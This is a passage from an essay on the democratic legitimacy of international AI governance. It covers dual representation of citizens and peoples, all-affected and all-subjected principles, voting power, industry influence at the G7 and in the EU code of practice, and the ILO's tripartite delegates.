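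They adapt Rawls's thought experiment by imagining representatives of citizens and representatives of peoples who don't know which citizen or people they represent. The representatives of peoples would refuse to let a simple head count settle everything, since their own people might be small. The representatives of citizens would refuse to leave all lawmaking to governments. Both would therefore accept a principle of equal legislative rights for citizens and peoples. A union can apply this principle with two linked chambers, or by counting one popular vote twice, as Switzerland does for constitutional amendments, which need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Each people decides for itself whether to join, leave or accept a change to the basic rules, and a majority of the others cannot force these decisions on it.

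Cheneval and Schimmelfennig object that theories like Bohman's do not explain how discussion turns into a decision, or what happens when it produces no agreement. They also think the lively exchange across borders that he relies on exists mainly among officials and other elites. The criticism is fair, because a right to put the deadline for reporting AI incidents on the agenda does little if no institution then has to vote on it.

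But their own proposal covers much less of the world, because they limit it to liberal democracies. It could suit the EU, or perhaps a club of democracies that shared AI rules, but not the UN or the World AI Cooperation Organization. They also admit that it favours peoples who have a state. For example, Estonians are represented as a people in the EU's institutions, while the much more numerous Catalans are not.

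### Habermas on citizens with two roles

Habermas justifies two kinds of representation by arguing that the same person has two reasonable aims. A resident of Berlin may want a European union strong enough to regulate companies that operate across the continent, because economic forces have outgrown national politics, according to the abstracts in *Two articles by Jürgen Habermas* (2012). The same resident may also want Germany to keep guaranteeing the courts, elections and social insurance that Germans already have.

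In *Democracy in Europe*, Habermas (2014) bases the EU on a "doubled" sovereign of European citizens and European peoples. He imagines the two founding the union together, so that neither the union nor its member states can simply command the other. He wants the European Parliament to gain the right to propose laws, and he wants laws in every policy field to require approval from both the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit.

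The two roles also help Habermas defend the unequal representation of citizens in the European Parliament. Estonia has seven seats and Germany has 96, or roughly one for every 196,000 Estonians and one for every 870,000 Germans. In the abstract reproduced in *Habermas on citizen equality in EU* (2017), he argues that this does not conflict with equality between citizens if each European is seen as a citizen of a state as well as of the union. As citizens of states, people have an interest in preserving their domestic institutions, which extra seats for small states help to protect.

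The founding is imaginary, however, and Hoeksma points out in *Concretizing Transnational Democracy* that French and Dutch voters rejected a constitution for Europe in 2005. He would replace the thought experiment with a simpler rule that if democratic states share the exercise of sovereignty, the organisation they set up to do it should be democratic too.

Habermas extends his idea to international politics in the interview *Discourse Theory and International Law* (von Bogdandy and Habermas, 2013). An election authorizes only one government, he argues, but a decision that many governments make together affects all their citizens. Even if every member of an international body were a proper democracy, an Estonian would still experience the body's rules partly as the work of foreign powers. Specialised bodies also cannot weigh side effects as a national cabinet can. For example, an AI safety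 forum might set a testing rule that cuts off clinics' access to a useful model, without anyone responsible for those clinics taking part in the decision.

He concludes that the international community should consist of states and citizens, and that it needs a world parliament with limited powers shared with the member states. He concedes that such a parliament would stand at the end of "a rather long legitimation chain".

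This theory only partly supports the EU's practice of signing declarations such as Pax Silica alongside its own members. Inside the union, every citizen is represented both through their own state and through the EU. In a forum with India or Kenya, EU citizens would still be represented in both ways, while everyone else would be represented only through their own state.

### Stakeholders without a state

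The political theorist Terry Macdonald relies less on states than any of these writers do. In *Citizens or stakeholders?*, Macdonald (2012) proposes that powerful organisations, including states, international bodies, campaign groups and corporations, should answer directly to the individuals whose autonomy their decisions are likely to constrain. Each organisation would have its own public, which could span many countries and would not need to match any country's population.

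Macdonald thinks elections are only one way to give these stakeholders control. Other arrangements can work if people can authorize a representative and later sanction or replace them. Suppose data labellers in Kenya and the Philippines join a union, which then negotiates with an AI laboratory over its rules for disturbing material. If the workers can instruct and dismiss the union's officers, the workers have given them a mandate independent of either country's government.

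This would make the laboratory answerable but not a representative. In Erman and Furendal's terms, the union would come closer to being a democratic agent than the laboratory would, because only the union's members have authorized someone to represent them.

The objection Macdonald takes most seriously is that the scheme abandons political equality. If only affected people take part in a decision, others in the same global society lose equal access to it, and somebody has to decide who is affected. The laboratory would be a bad choice to decide this, because it could pick whichever public was easiest to satisfy.

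### The public of one national decision

In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) introduce the problem with a novel in which a billionaire fires sulphur into the sky from Texas to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather, while others get worse storms. The problem is whether people elsewhere should have a say, even if the United States were well governed and its citizens approved.

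Frontier AI raises the same question. Suppose an American laboratory has a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. The US government must decide whether the laboratory may publish the model's weights or only rent out access, on conditions that foreign customers must obey.

Robert Goodin, an American political philosopher, pointed out in 2007 that the all-affected principle is circular if it gives a say to the people a decision turns out to affect, because who they are depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. He therefore included everyone any possible decision might affect. Publication could expose an Australian hospital to attack, while a refusal to publish could deprive it of a tool for repairing its systems, so its patients get a say whichever is chosen. Applied consistently, this rule leads to something like a worldwide vote on almost everything.

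The twentieth-century democratic theorist Robert Dahl recognized that giving everyone affected by a decision a say in it could mean extending votes across borders. He called the principle very likely the best general one available, then recalled a friend's half-serious remark that Latin Americans should vote in US elections.

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser thought that a principle under which nearly everyone counts in nearly every decision could not identify a public. In *Scales of Justice* (2008) she instead defended the all-subjected principle, but interpreted subjection broadly to include anyone living under a governance structure that sets the ground rules for their dealings with others. Such structures include the World Trade Organization as well as states.

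| Principle | Who would have a say about the model |
|---|---|
| All-affected, in Goodin's version | Anyone whom any possible decision might affect, so probably the whole world |
| All-affected, for important interests only | People whose safety, health or living depends on it, such as patients of hospitals with vulnerable software |
| All-subjected, counting only state law | People and companies who must obey US law |
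| All-subjected, in Fraser's version | The same people, and those abroad who must live under the conditions of access |

Under the all-subjected principle, foreign customers gain a claim to be heard if the government attaches conditions that they have to obey. If it instead lets the laboratory publish the weights freely, nobody abroad has to obey anything, so nobody there gains a claim, although many more people are at risk. A government could therefore reduce the number of people it answers to by declining to regulate. This seems a serious defect in the principle when it is applied to frontier AI, where much of the danger comes from what governments leave companies free to do.

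Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it anyway. That makes sense, since having to obey a law is one way of being affected by it. But it brings back the worry about size. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one and argues that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which is what its defenders wanted it to do.

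However, not everyone affected needs a vote. Fung and Gray list weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak or a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire. If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no way to influence it, something may have gone wrong that is worth investigating. Used this way, the principle would oblige the US government to examine the risk to Australian hospitals and hear their objections before deciding.

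### Power in proportion to stakes

If people's interests entitle them to a say, it is hard to see why everyone's say should be equal. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. On their view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election.

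Suppose ten people vote on whether a laboratory must warn hospitals about a flaw within a day. Eight of them would have to work late and would each lose one unit of well-being. The other two are patients who would each gain ten. If each person has one vote, the warning loses eight to two, although it would do more good than harm. If votes are weighted by how much each person stands to gain or lose, it wins twenty to eight.

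Everyday institutions do a rough version of this. Fung and Gray's example is the parent-teacher association, which admits the parents at a school and not the whole neighbourhood. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare the rule with a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that gives everyone equal voting power to divide among decisions as they choose. The data labellers could then use most of their voting power on working conditions and none on chip exports. People would remain equal overall, and they would have to reveal their priorities by giving up influence over other decisions.

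Stakes are hard to measure. A laboratory could say that its survival depends on a rule while each member of the public has only a little to lose. Part of the answer is that the theory counts only people's stakes, so a company's stake is no more than what its owners, workers and customers stand to gain or lose. Proportionality also gives different results for different AI questions. A catastrophe could kill almost anyone, which favours near equality across the world, whereas the pay of data labellers concerns a few identifiable groups. But estimates of catastrophic risk vary so widely that any official table of stakes would itself be disputed.

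### From an Estonian voter to a UN text

In practice, AI forums rely on a single chain of authorization for each country. For example, an Estonian might want hospitals to hear about AI incidents quickly while the UN is negotiating a text on the registry.

1. She votes for a party in the 101-seat parliament. Her one vote has to express her views on taxes, Russia and schools as well as AI, so her opinion about hospitals hardly registers. Tens of thousands of her neighbours, who have no citizenship of any country, cannot vote for the parliament at all.
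2. The parliament supports a coalition government. Parties that lost drop out of the chain here, and the winners trade some of their promises for others. AI may not come up in their agreement.
3. The government assigns the file to a ministry. A ministry of the economy will probably care more about start-ups, and a health ministry more about hospitals. The officials also know more than the ministers who are supposed to direct them. Bohman describes how such relationships can reverse, so that the agents come to control the people they work for.
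4. The ministry instructs a negotiator. Instructions have to leave room for bargaining, and the negotiator may give up early warnings for hospitals in return for better protection of Estonian data. Since much of this happens in private, the voter cannot tell whether her government lost the point or never raised it.
5. The negotiator agrees on a text with 192 other governments. She had no part in choosing any of them, and some of their citizens had no part in it either.

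A parliament can sometimes correct a failure of representation by refusing to ratify a treaty, but by then it can usually only accept or reject the whole text. Most international agreements on AI are nonbinding declarations that need no ratification, so parliaments may never vote on them.

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig see long chains of delegation as a drawback of size. Larger political units can deal with larger problems, but they have to delegate more. Modern states made up for some of the lost participation with constitutional rights, which protect people even when their votes count for little. AI forums have lengthened the chain again without adding comparable rights, so the Estonian could not go to court over being ignored in a UN text.

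In the EU, she also has a second, shorter chain of representation. She helps elect Estonia's seven members of the European Parliament, which passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, before the national ministers gave their final approval in May. The Parliament can also block international agreements. In 2012 it rejected ACTA, an anti-counterfeiting treaty, by 478 votes to 39, even though the EU and the governments of 22 member states had already signed it.

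The second chain also has weaknesses. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig note that only the European Commission could formally propose laws, that the Parliament had less power than the Council in foreign and defence policy, and that people tended to vote in European elections on national issues. The Parliament's limited power in foreign policy matters most for AI negotiations, because a declaration agreed at a summit can bypass it much as it bypasses national parliaments. They found the largest deficits at the national level, where most parliaments had little control over what their ministers did in the Council.

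### What one vote per state does to a voter's influence

Even if representatives at every level conveyed their citizens' views in full, citizens of different countries would not have the same influence. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, calculated the size of the difference in 1946, when the new United Nations had made the question topical.

Penrose measured influence by the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome. In a yes-or-no vote, this happens only when everyone else splits evenly. If the *n* other people vote as though tossing fair coins, the chance of an exact tie among them is *n*!/((*n*/2)!)² divided by 2ⁿ. For large *n* this is close to √(2/(π*n*)), so making *n* a hundred times larger only cuts the chance to about a tenth, from about 8% when *n* is 100 to 0.8% when *n* is 10,000.

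In a two-tier vote, citizens vote at home, and each government then casts its country's vote. A citizen's influence is the chance of deciding the home vote multiplied by the chance that the country's vote decides the second. Estonia has about 1.37 million people, so each has roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance of deciding the home vote. In India, with about 1.46 billion people, the chance is roughly 1 in 48,000. If 193 states have one vote each, each state has about a 1 in 17 chance of deciding the second vote. The Estonian's combined chance is therefore about 1 in 25,500, and the Indian's is about 1 in 830,000. Because the second chance is the same for both, the ratio of their combined chances depends only on population and is √(1,460/1.37), or about 33.

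Penrose's solution was to give each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population. India, with 1,066 times Estonia's population, would then have 33 times as many votes. Poland argued unsuccessfully for this rule in the 2007 negotiations over the EU's voting system.

The calculation assumes that everyone votes, including babies, that each person is equally likely to vote yes or no, and that nobody's vote depends on anyone else's. It also assumes that governments obey the majority at home and that a simple majority of states decides. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientists Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi criticized the assumption that votes behave like independent coin tosses. If a million people voted that way, the yes vote would almost always be between 49.8% and 50.2%. Real elections are seldom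 so close, because voters react to the same events and listen to one another.

Using American and European election results, Gelman and his colleagues found that the chance of casting a decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, not to its square root. This makes equal votes for states look less fair than they do under the square-root rule, because an Estonian would have about 1,000 times an Indian's influence. Votes in proportion to population would be roughly fair.

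However, AI forums mostly work by consensus, so the vote these figures describe seldom takes place. If each state can block a text, all states again have equal power at the second tier, and the formal imbalance between their citizens remains. In practice, other delegations will try much harder to satisfy India than Estonia, which may offset some of this imbalance. The figures are best read as a measure of the formal rule's effect before any political bargaining.

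Penrose did not consider parties without voters, but his model seems to imply that the people such parties affect have no influence through them. If a government does not depend on elections, its citizens' chance of influence at the first tier is zero, and multiplying that by the state's share of power still gives zero. The same is true of people who use Salesforce's software or lose work because of it. Giving Laos more votes, or Salesforce a seat, would change what their leaders could achieve without giving any of these people more influence.

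### What this would change in AI forums

Parliamentary mandates would be the easiest change to make. In Denmark, ministers take their position on important EU laws to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate, and they cannot go ahead if a majority opposes it. Other parliaments could require the same for AI talks, in closed session where necessary, and insist on seeing nonbinding declarations as well as treaties. The Estonian in our example could then learn whether her government had asked for early warnings to hospitals. Such mandates need no international agreement, but they don't help people whose parliament is not freely elected.

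A more ambitious proposal is two-chamber approval, which would require a chamber of states and a chamber of citizens to both consent to a rule on frontier AI. Some reformers would choose the second chamber by lot, as a citizens' assembly. Another option is to fill it with members of national parliaments, as the Council of Europe does with its Parliamentary Assembly. The Assembly gave an opinion on the Council's draft AI treaty in 2024 but could not block the treaty, so it fell short of being a second chamber in Habermas's sense.

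A forum without a second chamber could count each vote twice, once by state and once by population. Many EU laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. At the UN, a similar rule would correct much of the imbalance in voting power between Estonians and Indians. But it would also give China's government extra weight for 1.4 billion people who cannot vote it out, so Cheneval and Schimmelfennig had good reason to limit their scheme to democracies.

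Affected groups without a state could have seats of their own. On the Arctic Council, where eight states decide by consensus, six organisations of Indigenous peoples have the right to full consultation but no vote. An AI forum could offer similar seats to data labellers' unions or to speakers of languages that models handle badly. Catalan speakers could then raise problems with a chatbot's Catalan without relying on the Spanish government. Bohman would also let these groups put items on the agenda and get decisions on them, which most consulted groups cannot do.

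Representation at several levels makes it harder to know whom to blame. Suppose the incident registry misses a serious accident. The laboratory says it followed the rule, the national regulator says the forum wrote the rule badly, the negotiators point to their parliaments' mandates, and the parliaments point to a compromise with the second chamber. Voters can punish only their own government, which may have been outvoted. The same problem arises in the European Union when ministers blame Brussels for laws they voted for. Every extra level is also another place to lobby, which favours large laboratories that can afford to be present at all of them over patients' groups that may struggle to cover one.

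Scharpf described a related danger in 1988, which he called the joint-decision trap. When a higher level needs the consent of the governments below it, each government can block changes to rules it benefits from, so bad policies survive. The EU took just over three years to adopt the AI Act after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of system that the original proposal barely covered.

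A single chain is not obviously clearer, though. The Estonian could not see what her negotiator had traded away. A public mandate would at least let her compare the instructions with the result. It is hardest to tell who is responsible when several bodies share the same task, and easier if parliaments set the instructions, negotiators write the text, the chambers accept or reject it, and one named agency enforces it.

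Delay is harder to avoid, and some AI decisions are too urgent for it. Two governments that need to warn each other about a runaway system should not have to consult a second chamber first. They could act at once, under an arrangement that lapses after a year unless their parliaments renew it. A permanent rule about which accidents to disclose to the rest of the world is less urgent, and the people it leaves uninformed have a much stronger claim to be consulted.

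## Whether equal seats offset unequal power

Equal speaking rights do little for a weak party if strong parties can listen and then do what they had already planned. From the early 1990s, political scientists in Germany debated whether international talks ever work differently, and they distinguished two ways of negotiating. In *bargaining*, parties exchange demands, threats and promises, and each judges an offer only by its own interests. In *arguing*, they try to convince one another by appealing to something both sides accept, such as an earlier treaty or scientific evidence. For example, a government is arguing if it shows a laboratory that an early incident report would have prevented a second attack.

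Thomas Risse, who took part in this debate, expected arguing to help small states and campaign groups, because a good reason can persuade without military power behind it.

### What changed minds in older negotiations

Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, report on case studies that examined this idea in talks on child labour, nuclear weapons, landmines, the International Criminal Court, trade and development, and climate change. They chose treaty talks as a hard test because diplomats arrive with instructions to pursue their countries' interests. Where possible, they compared what the same delegation said at different stages, and they interviewed participants. They looked for results that the balance of power could not explain, such as a strong party changing both its position and its reasons when nothing outside the talks had changed.

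The researchers soon found that they could not fully separate arguing from bargaining. Almost every exchange mixed the two, since delegates who make demands also justify them. The researchers also could not tell whether a delegate sincerely sought the best answer or only wanted to win. Nicole Deitelhoff and Harald Müller, who both worked on the project, stressed this problem in later work. It is a difficulty for Habermas's theory, whose conditions for a fair discourse require participants to mean what they say.

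But sincerity mattered less than the researchers had expected. A delegate who keeps repeating the same line can block a text but can rarely shape it. To influence others, even a cynical delegate has to answer objections and seem open to persuasion, and may then have to accept an unwelcome conclusion. Risse calls this "argumentative entrapment". At a review conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, a diplomat from a nuclear-armed state lost a dispute when he seemed to challenge the treaty's existing duty to disarm. In several of the cases, stronger parties moved towards arguments that weaker ones had made.

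Deitelhoff studied the talks on the International Criminal Court. The 1994 draft by UN lawyers gave the Security Council, and so its five permanent members, considerable control over what the court could investigate. In Rome four years later, 120 states voted for a court whose prosecutor can open cases independently. Seven voted against, including the United States and China. About 60 mostly small and middle-sized states had promoted this stronger court with a coalition of campaign groups. The campaigners had no vote, but more than 200 organisations attended, and one of them lent legal experts to small delegations such as Sierra Leone's. Ulbert and colleagues add that the American delegation lost the others' trust by behaving inconsistently, and that arguments had more effect in public sessions than in private ones.

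Persuasion was not the only cause. Britain left the permanent members' camp after a 1997 election brought in a new government. France changed its position after winning a clause that let it reject the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years, which looks like an ordinary bargain.

The United States also kept its power to act outside the talks. The small states won the argument over the text, but they could not bind the United States, the strongest state, to it. The United States never joined the court, and it got about 100 countries to promise not to hand over Americans, in some cases by threatening to cut their aid. In 2025 it imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges.

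Governments had long treated landmines as a military question, and campaigners gained access only when the negotiations moved to a different forum. A study by the International Committee of the Red Cross then found that landmines had modest military value and greatly damaged many societies. After that, governments could support a ban without seeming to neglect their defences.

These studies are better at explaining how argument can work than at proving that it does. Only four of the eight cases had written records, and the eight seem to include two phases of the climate talks as separate cases. Many interviewees could not remember who had argued what, and the project lost its funding before researchers had finished some of the studies. None of the conditions they tested, such as public sessions or a dense set of shared rules, reliably made arguments effective. The researchers also did not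 examine whether states later kept to the agreements.

Perhaps the most useful finding for AI forums is that campaigners influenced these talks without equal standing. They could enter the building, supply facts and suggest wording to friendly governments, but they could not vote. This is a good reason to give many people the right to speak, but less reason to think that weak parties need exactly the same seat as everyone else. AI delegates also have fewer earlier agreements to appeal to than nuclear diplomats had. In talks on an incident registry, they might have to borrow from aviation, where states have long had a duty to investigate crashes.

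### Executives at the leaders' table in Évian

The seating at the G7's working lunch in June 2026 suggested equality. According to Axios, Donald Trump sat between Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, while Emmanuel Macron sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the guests also included the head of a smaller AI company from each of the other six G7 countries, such as Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI.

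The executives used their seats to propose new institutions. Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Amodei wanted countries to cooperate, without China, on access to frontier models, trade in chips, and dangers such as bioterrorism, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Altman proposed an international forum that would set testing standards and analyse risks impartially.

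The lunch produced no binding commitments, although Canada agreed that the United States could lead, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Trump and his officials discussed a US-led effort on standards at the same meeting, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), and they may well have wanted one already. Their agreement with the executives does not show who persuaded whom, so it does not establish that the companies set the agenda.

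It is uncertain what people said, because the meeting was closed and the account of Amodei's remarks comes from an anonymous source. The claim that other leaders accepted American leadership comes from Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI and so had a stake in whether they did (Quartz, 2026).

An event a few days earlier is better evidence of who held power. The US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access for all customers to comply. Neither Amodei nor Macron could veto the order, although people in France lost access too. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". His agreement at the lunch is therefore hard to interpret. The Americans may have convinced him, or he may have thought Canada had no good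 alternative for now.

Brookings thinks the G7 should accept the proposal for a standards body, but with changes. Governments and civil society should help write the standards, and governments should be able to enforce them. The standards should cover how companies treat competitors and customers as well as technical matters. One precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. A country that ignores its standards risks being blacklisted, which makes banks wary of doing business there. Without the changes Brookings recommends, the new body would let companies avoid conflicting national rules, and governments could appear to be acting.

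### A shared title in the AI for Good Global Commission

The AI for Good Global Commission goes further than the G7 did by making executives and national leaders members of the same body. Tanner and colleagues name leaders from Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, none of which hosts a leading frontier laboratory. The companies include Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. To a large extent, the Commission brings suppliers together with some of their customers. Togo's representative might speak for as long as Nvidia's, but losing Togo's orders would hardly affect Nvidia, while Togo would struggle to find comparable chips elsewhere.

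The ITU convenes the Commission, which probably gives it more influence over the agenda than most members have. The first meeting took place during the ITU's own summit and prioritized the 2.2 billion people still offline, a familiar subject for a telecommunications agency. The Commission was modeled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010 and which Paul Kagame also co-chaired. The Broadband Commission set non-binding targets for cheaper and wider internet access.

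Many member governments no doubt share this priority, so it does not prove that the ITU imposed its own. But a chipmaker, a cloud provider and a president can also agree on it without giving anything up, and the companies would gain customers. The three would disagree much more about a duty to report incidents.

The Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) had already warned about this kind of influence. Whoever convenes a forum defines the issues and chooses whom to approach, and participants funded by a company are unlikely to oppose it strongly. For a small country, the Commission's terms of reference therefore matter more than its list of members. The title of commissioner would be worth more if any member could add an item to the agenda, see drafts in time to consult an expert, and publish a dissent.

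### The EU's code of practice

The EU gave outsiders a larger part in drafting when it prepared its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and, in the case of the most capable models, manage serious risks. The code sets out how they can do so. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process, which began in September 2024. Independent experts wrote the text and chaired four working groups, through which participants could comment on three drafts.

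But the process treated participants differently. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office may invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others may "support the process". The providers also had separate workshops with the experts writing the drafts. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access. Other participants mostly had to make their points in large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

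The European Commission justified the workshops by saying that the providers were the code's main addressees, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. This reasoning is close to the all-subjected principle, since it gives those who must follow the rules a better hearing than those the rules are meant to protect. It is a good reason to hold technical sessions, because only a developer knows how long a test takes, but a weaker reason to give developers a separate hearing on which risks they should have to assess.

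The third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the risks providers had to assess to a list of risks they might consider. Campaigners suspected industry pressure. The change suited the companies and came after they had met the drafters, but that doesn't show that they caused it. The drafters might also have thought that other laws dealt with discrimination well enough.

The EU's main advantage over the G7 lunch was that it already had a law. When the final code appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Declining to sign all or part of the code did not exempt a provider from the AI Act. It would have to comply in some other way or leave the European market.

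Companies have a stronger position in the bodies that write technical standards under the same law. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* finds that more than half of the members of the joint committee responsible for these standards represent companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. This majority does not prove that the companies got the rules they wanted. But taking part in standard-setting is often too expensive for smaller organisations, and a patients' group that cannot afford to attend gains very little from its right to do so.

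### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits that began at Bletchley Park have admitted more people over time without giving them much more control over the results. Few civil society groups took part at Bletchley in 2023. The 2025 Paris summit had a steering committee and working groups with members from outside government but restricted access to the main event. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 admitted the general public and put civil society sessions on the main programme.

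Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, welcome this progress but argue that the wider discussions still had little connection to the governments' decisions. Civil society could not attend on the day India's prime minister addressed heads of state and senior executives. The paper describes a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite more civil society groups to speak but still exclude most of them from setting the agenda and making decisions.

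Part of the problem is that the summits have no secretariat or permanent rules. Each host invents its own procedure, so groups often learn late how they can contribute, and nobody is responsible for checking whether earlier promises were kept. This favours participants with money. A large company can send staff to any capital at short notice, while a small organisation may need months to raise the fare. The small organisation also has to choose among many forums. The Carnegie Council estimated that there were around 600 nonbinding initiatives on technology governance in 2021, and thought that deciding which ones to join could be a full-time job.

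Hickok and colleagues took part in the summit process and want more influence for groups like their own, so their account comes from an interested party. A stronger test would compare successive drafts of a declaration with what each group requested. The New Delhi text gives them some support, however. They report that it endorses multistakeholder cooperation and wider access to AI, but falls short on human rights and sets up no way to track its voluntary commitments.

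Governments could also decline to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. In New Delhi, more than 90 countries signed, including the United States and China. The Indian hosts may have been more persuasive, but a declaration that creates no obligations is also much easier to sign.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is domestic, but it let companies sign alongside a president, which no major AI forum has done. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for four layers of checks, including outside reviews and supervision by an independent board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives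 sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the standards as voluntary.

The comparison with a constitution is poor because a constitution normally gives somebody the power to overrule those in charge, whereas the accord, as Basu puts it, leaves the companies to police themselves. Trump's signature endorsed the companies' promises but created no public check on whether they kept them. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, so Congress could still create such a check.

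Equal standing can weaken accountability when one party's job is to regulate the rest. Trump had power over these companies, as his order to Anthropic in June had shown, but he chose not to use it here. Signing as one party among several made that choice look like a deal between partners, although he was the only signatory voters had elected to supervise the others.

### Agenda, drafting, information and exit

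*Exit*, a party's ability to walk away from a forum or get what it wants elsewhere, best explains why equal seats can leave power so unequal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational parties would divide the gains from an agreement when each has a fallback. In the simplest case, each gets the value of its fallback plus half the gain from the agreement. If the agreement is worth *V* in total and the fallbacks are worth *a* and *b*, the first party gets *a* + (*V* − *a* − *b*)/2.

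Suppose an incident registry is worth 10 units in all to a laboratory and a group of hospitals. If the talks fail, the laboratory still has 6 and the hospitals have 1. An agreement adds 3, which they split equally, so the laboratory ends up with 7.5 and the hospitals with 2.5. Equal seats and speaking time would not change this result, because the calculation depends only on the registry's total value and what each side has if the talks fail. Now suppose a law would require basic reports even if the talks failed, which lowers the laboratory's fallback to 4 and raises the hospitals' to 4. An agreement now adds 2, and each side ends up with 5.

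The model leaves out persuasion because it treats what each party wants as fixed. The landmine talks show that this assumption can be wrong, since new facts changed what governments believed they would lose. The model fits the contrast between the EU's code and the lunch at Évian fairly well, but these are only two cases, and they also differed in length, openness and purpose.

Powerful parties can also take a decision out of international forums. Olivier Alais, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, gives an example from February 2026. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and blacklisted the company when it refused. Within hours, the Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI that had apparently similar safeguards. Two companies and a government department negotiated limits on military AI that could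 affect people in many countries, and an equal seat at the UN gives those countries no say in a procurement contract.

A forum's own rules can do little about exit. The most important right a forum can grant is probably a share in the drafting. The campaigners in Rome had no vote, but they worked with delegations that could propose wording. Civil society groups at the AI summits had many chances to speak but no reliable way to get their points into the text. A forum could let such groups propose amendments and require the drafters to answer each one in writing.

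Drafting rights are of little use without information, and this may be a bigger problem for AI than it was in the older cases. The Red Cross could study the effects of landmines without asking the manufacturers, but nobody can study an unreleased model without the laboratory's help. Unless a forum can make laboratories share test results with all the other participants, those participants will have to argue from facts the laboratories selected. Small delegations also need people who can understand the results. Governments or foundations could lend them engineers, as campaigners lent lawyers to Sierra Leone.

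Whoever sets the agenda can settle some questions before anyone speaks. The theme of the lunch at Évian was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". A guest could have asked whether some systems should not be deployed at all, but rapid deployment was already the premise of the discussion. Still, Bohman's right to add agenda items seems less valuable than a share in the drafting, because drafters can ignore an item.

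None of these cases compares forums that differed in only one right, so this ranking rests on judgment. The EU's code may offer the best chance of a measured result, because its drafts are public. If the comments on each draft were public too, researchers could trace which requests reached the final text, and whether model providers' requests did so more often than others'.

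## Whether a party's right to speak for others can be checked

Giving someone a role in the drafting helps patients or data labellers only if that person speaks for them. People who put domestic legitimacy first would check this before the talks begin, while defenders of sovereign equality expect strong parties to use any such check against weak ones. International organisations have tried several kinds of check since 1919, and the results give some support to both sides.

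### Four delegates from every country

The governments that negotiated the Treaty of Versailles created the International Labour Organization (ILO) to set labour standards, and it is now a UN agency. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's yearly conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, every delegate votes individually, so a country's employer and worker delegates can vote against each other and against their own government.

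The conference needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a convention, the ILO's name for a treaty. If every delegate votes, governments have half of the votes, and employers and workers have a quarter each. Even if all the governments agree, they need the votes of a third of the other delegates. Employers cannot block a convention on their own, but they can if slightly more than a sixth of the government delegates join them.

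Each government names all four of its country's delegates, so it could choose employers' and workers' delegates who favour it. To prevent this, the constitution requires it to choose them in agreement with the country's "most representative" organisations, if such organisations exist. A workers' delegate chosen this way comes fairly close to being a democratic agent, at least for union members who elect their leaders.

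A union that the government has passed over can file an objection with a Credentials Committee, which has one member each from governments, employers and workers. The committee asks the government for its reasons and reports to the conference. Only the conference can refuse to admit a delegate, and this requires two-thirds of the votes cast. The committee also hears complaints that a government has not paid a delegate's travel costs, because withholding the money is a simpler way to silence a union than replacing its candidate. If problems persist, the committee can propose that the government report on how it chooses its delegates.

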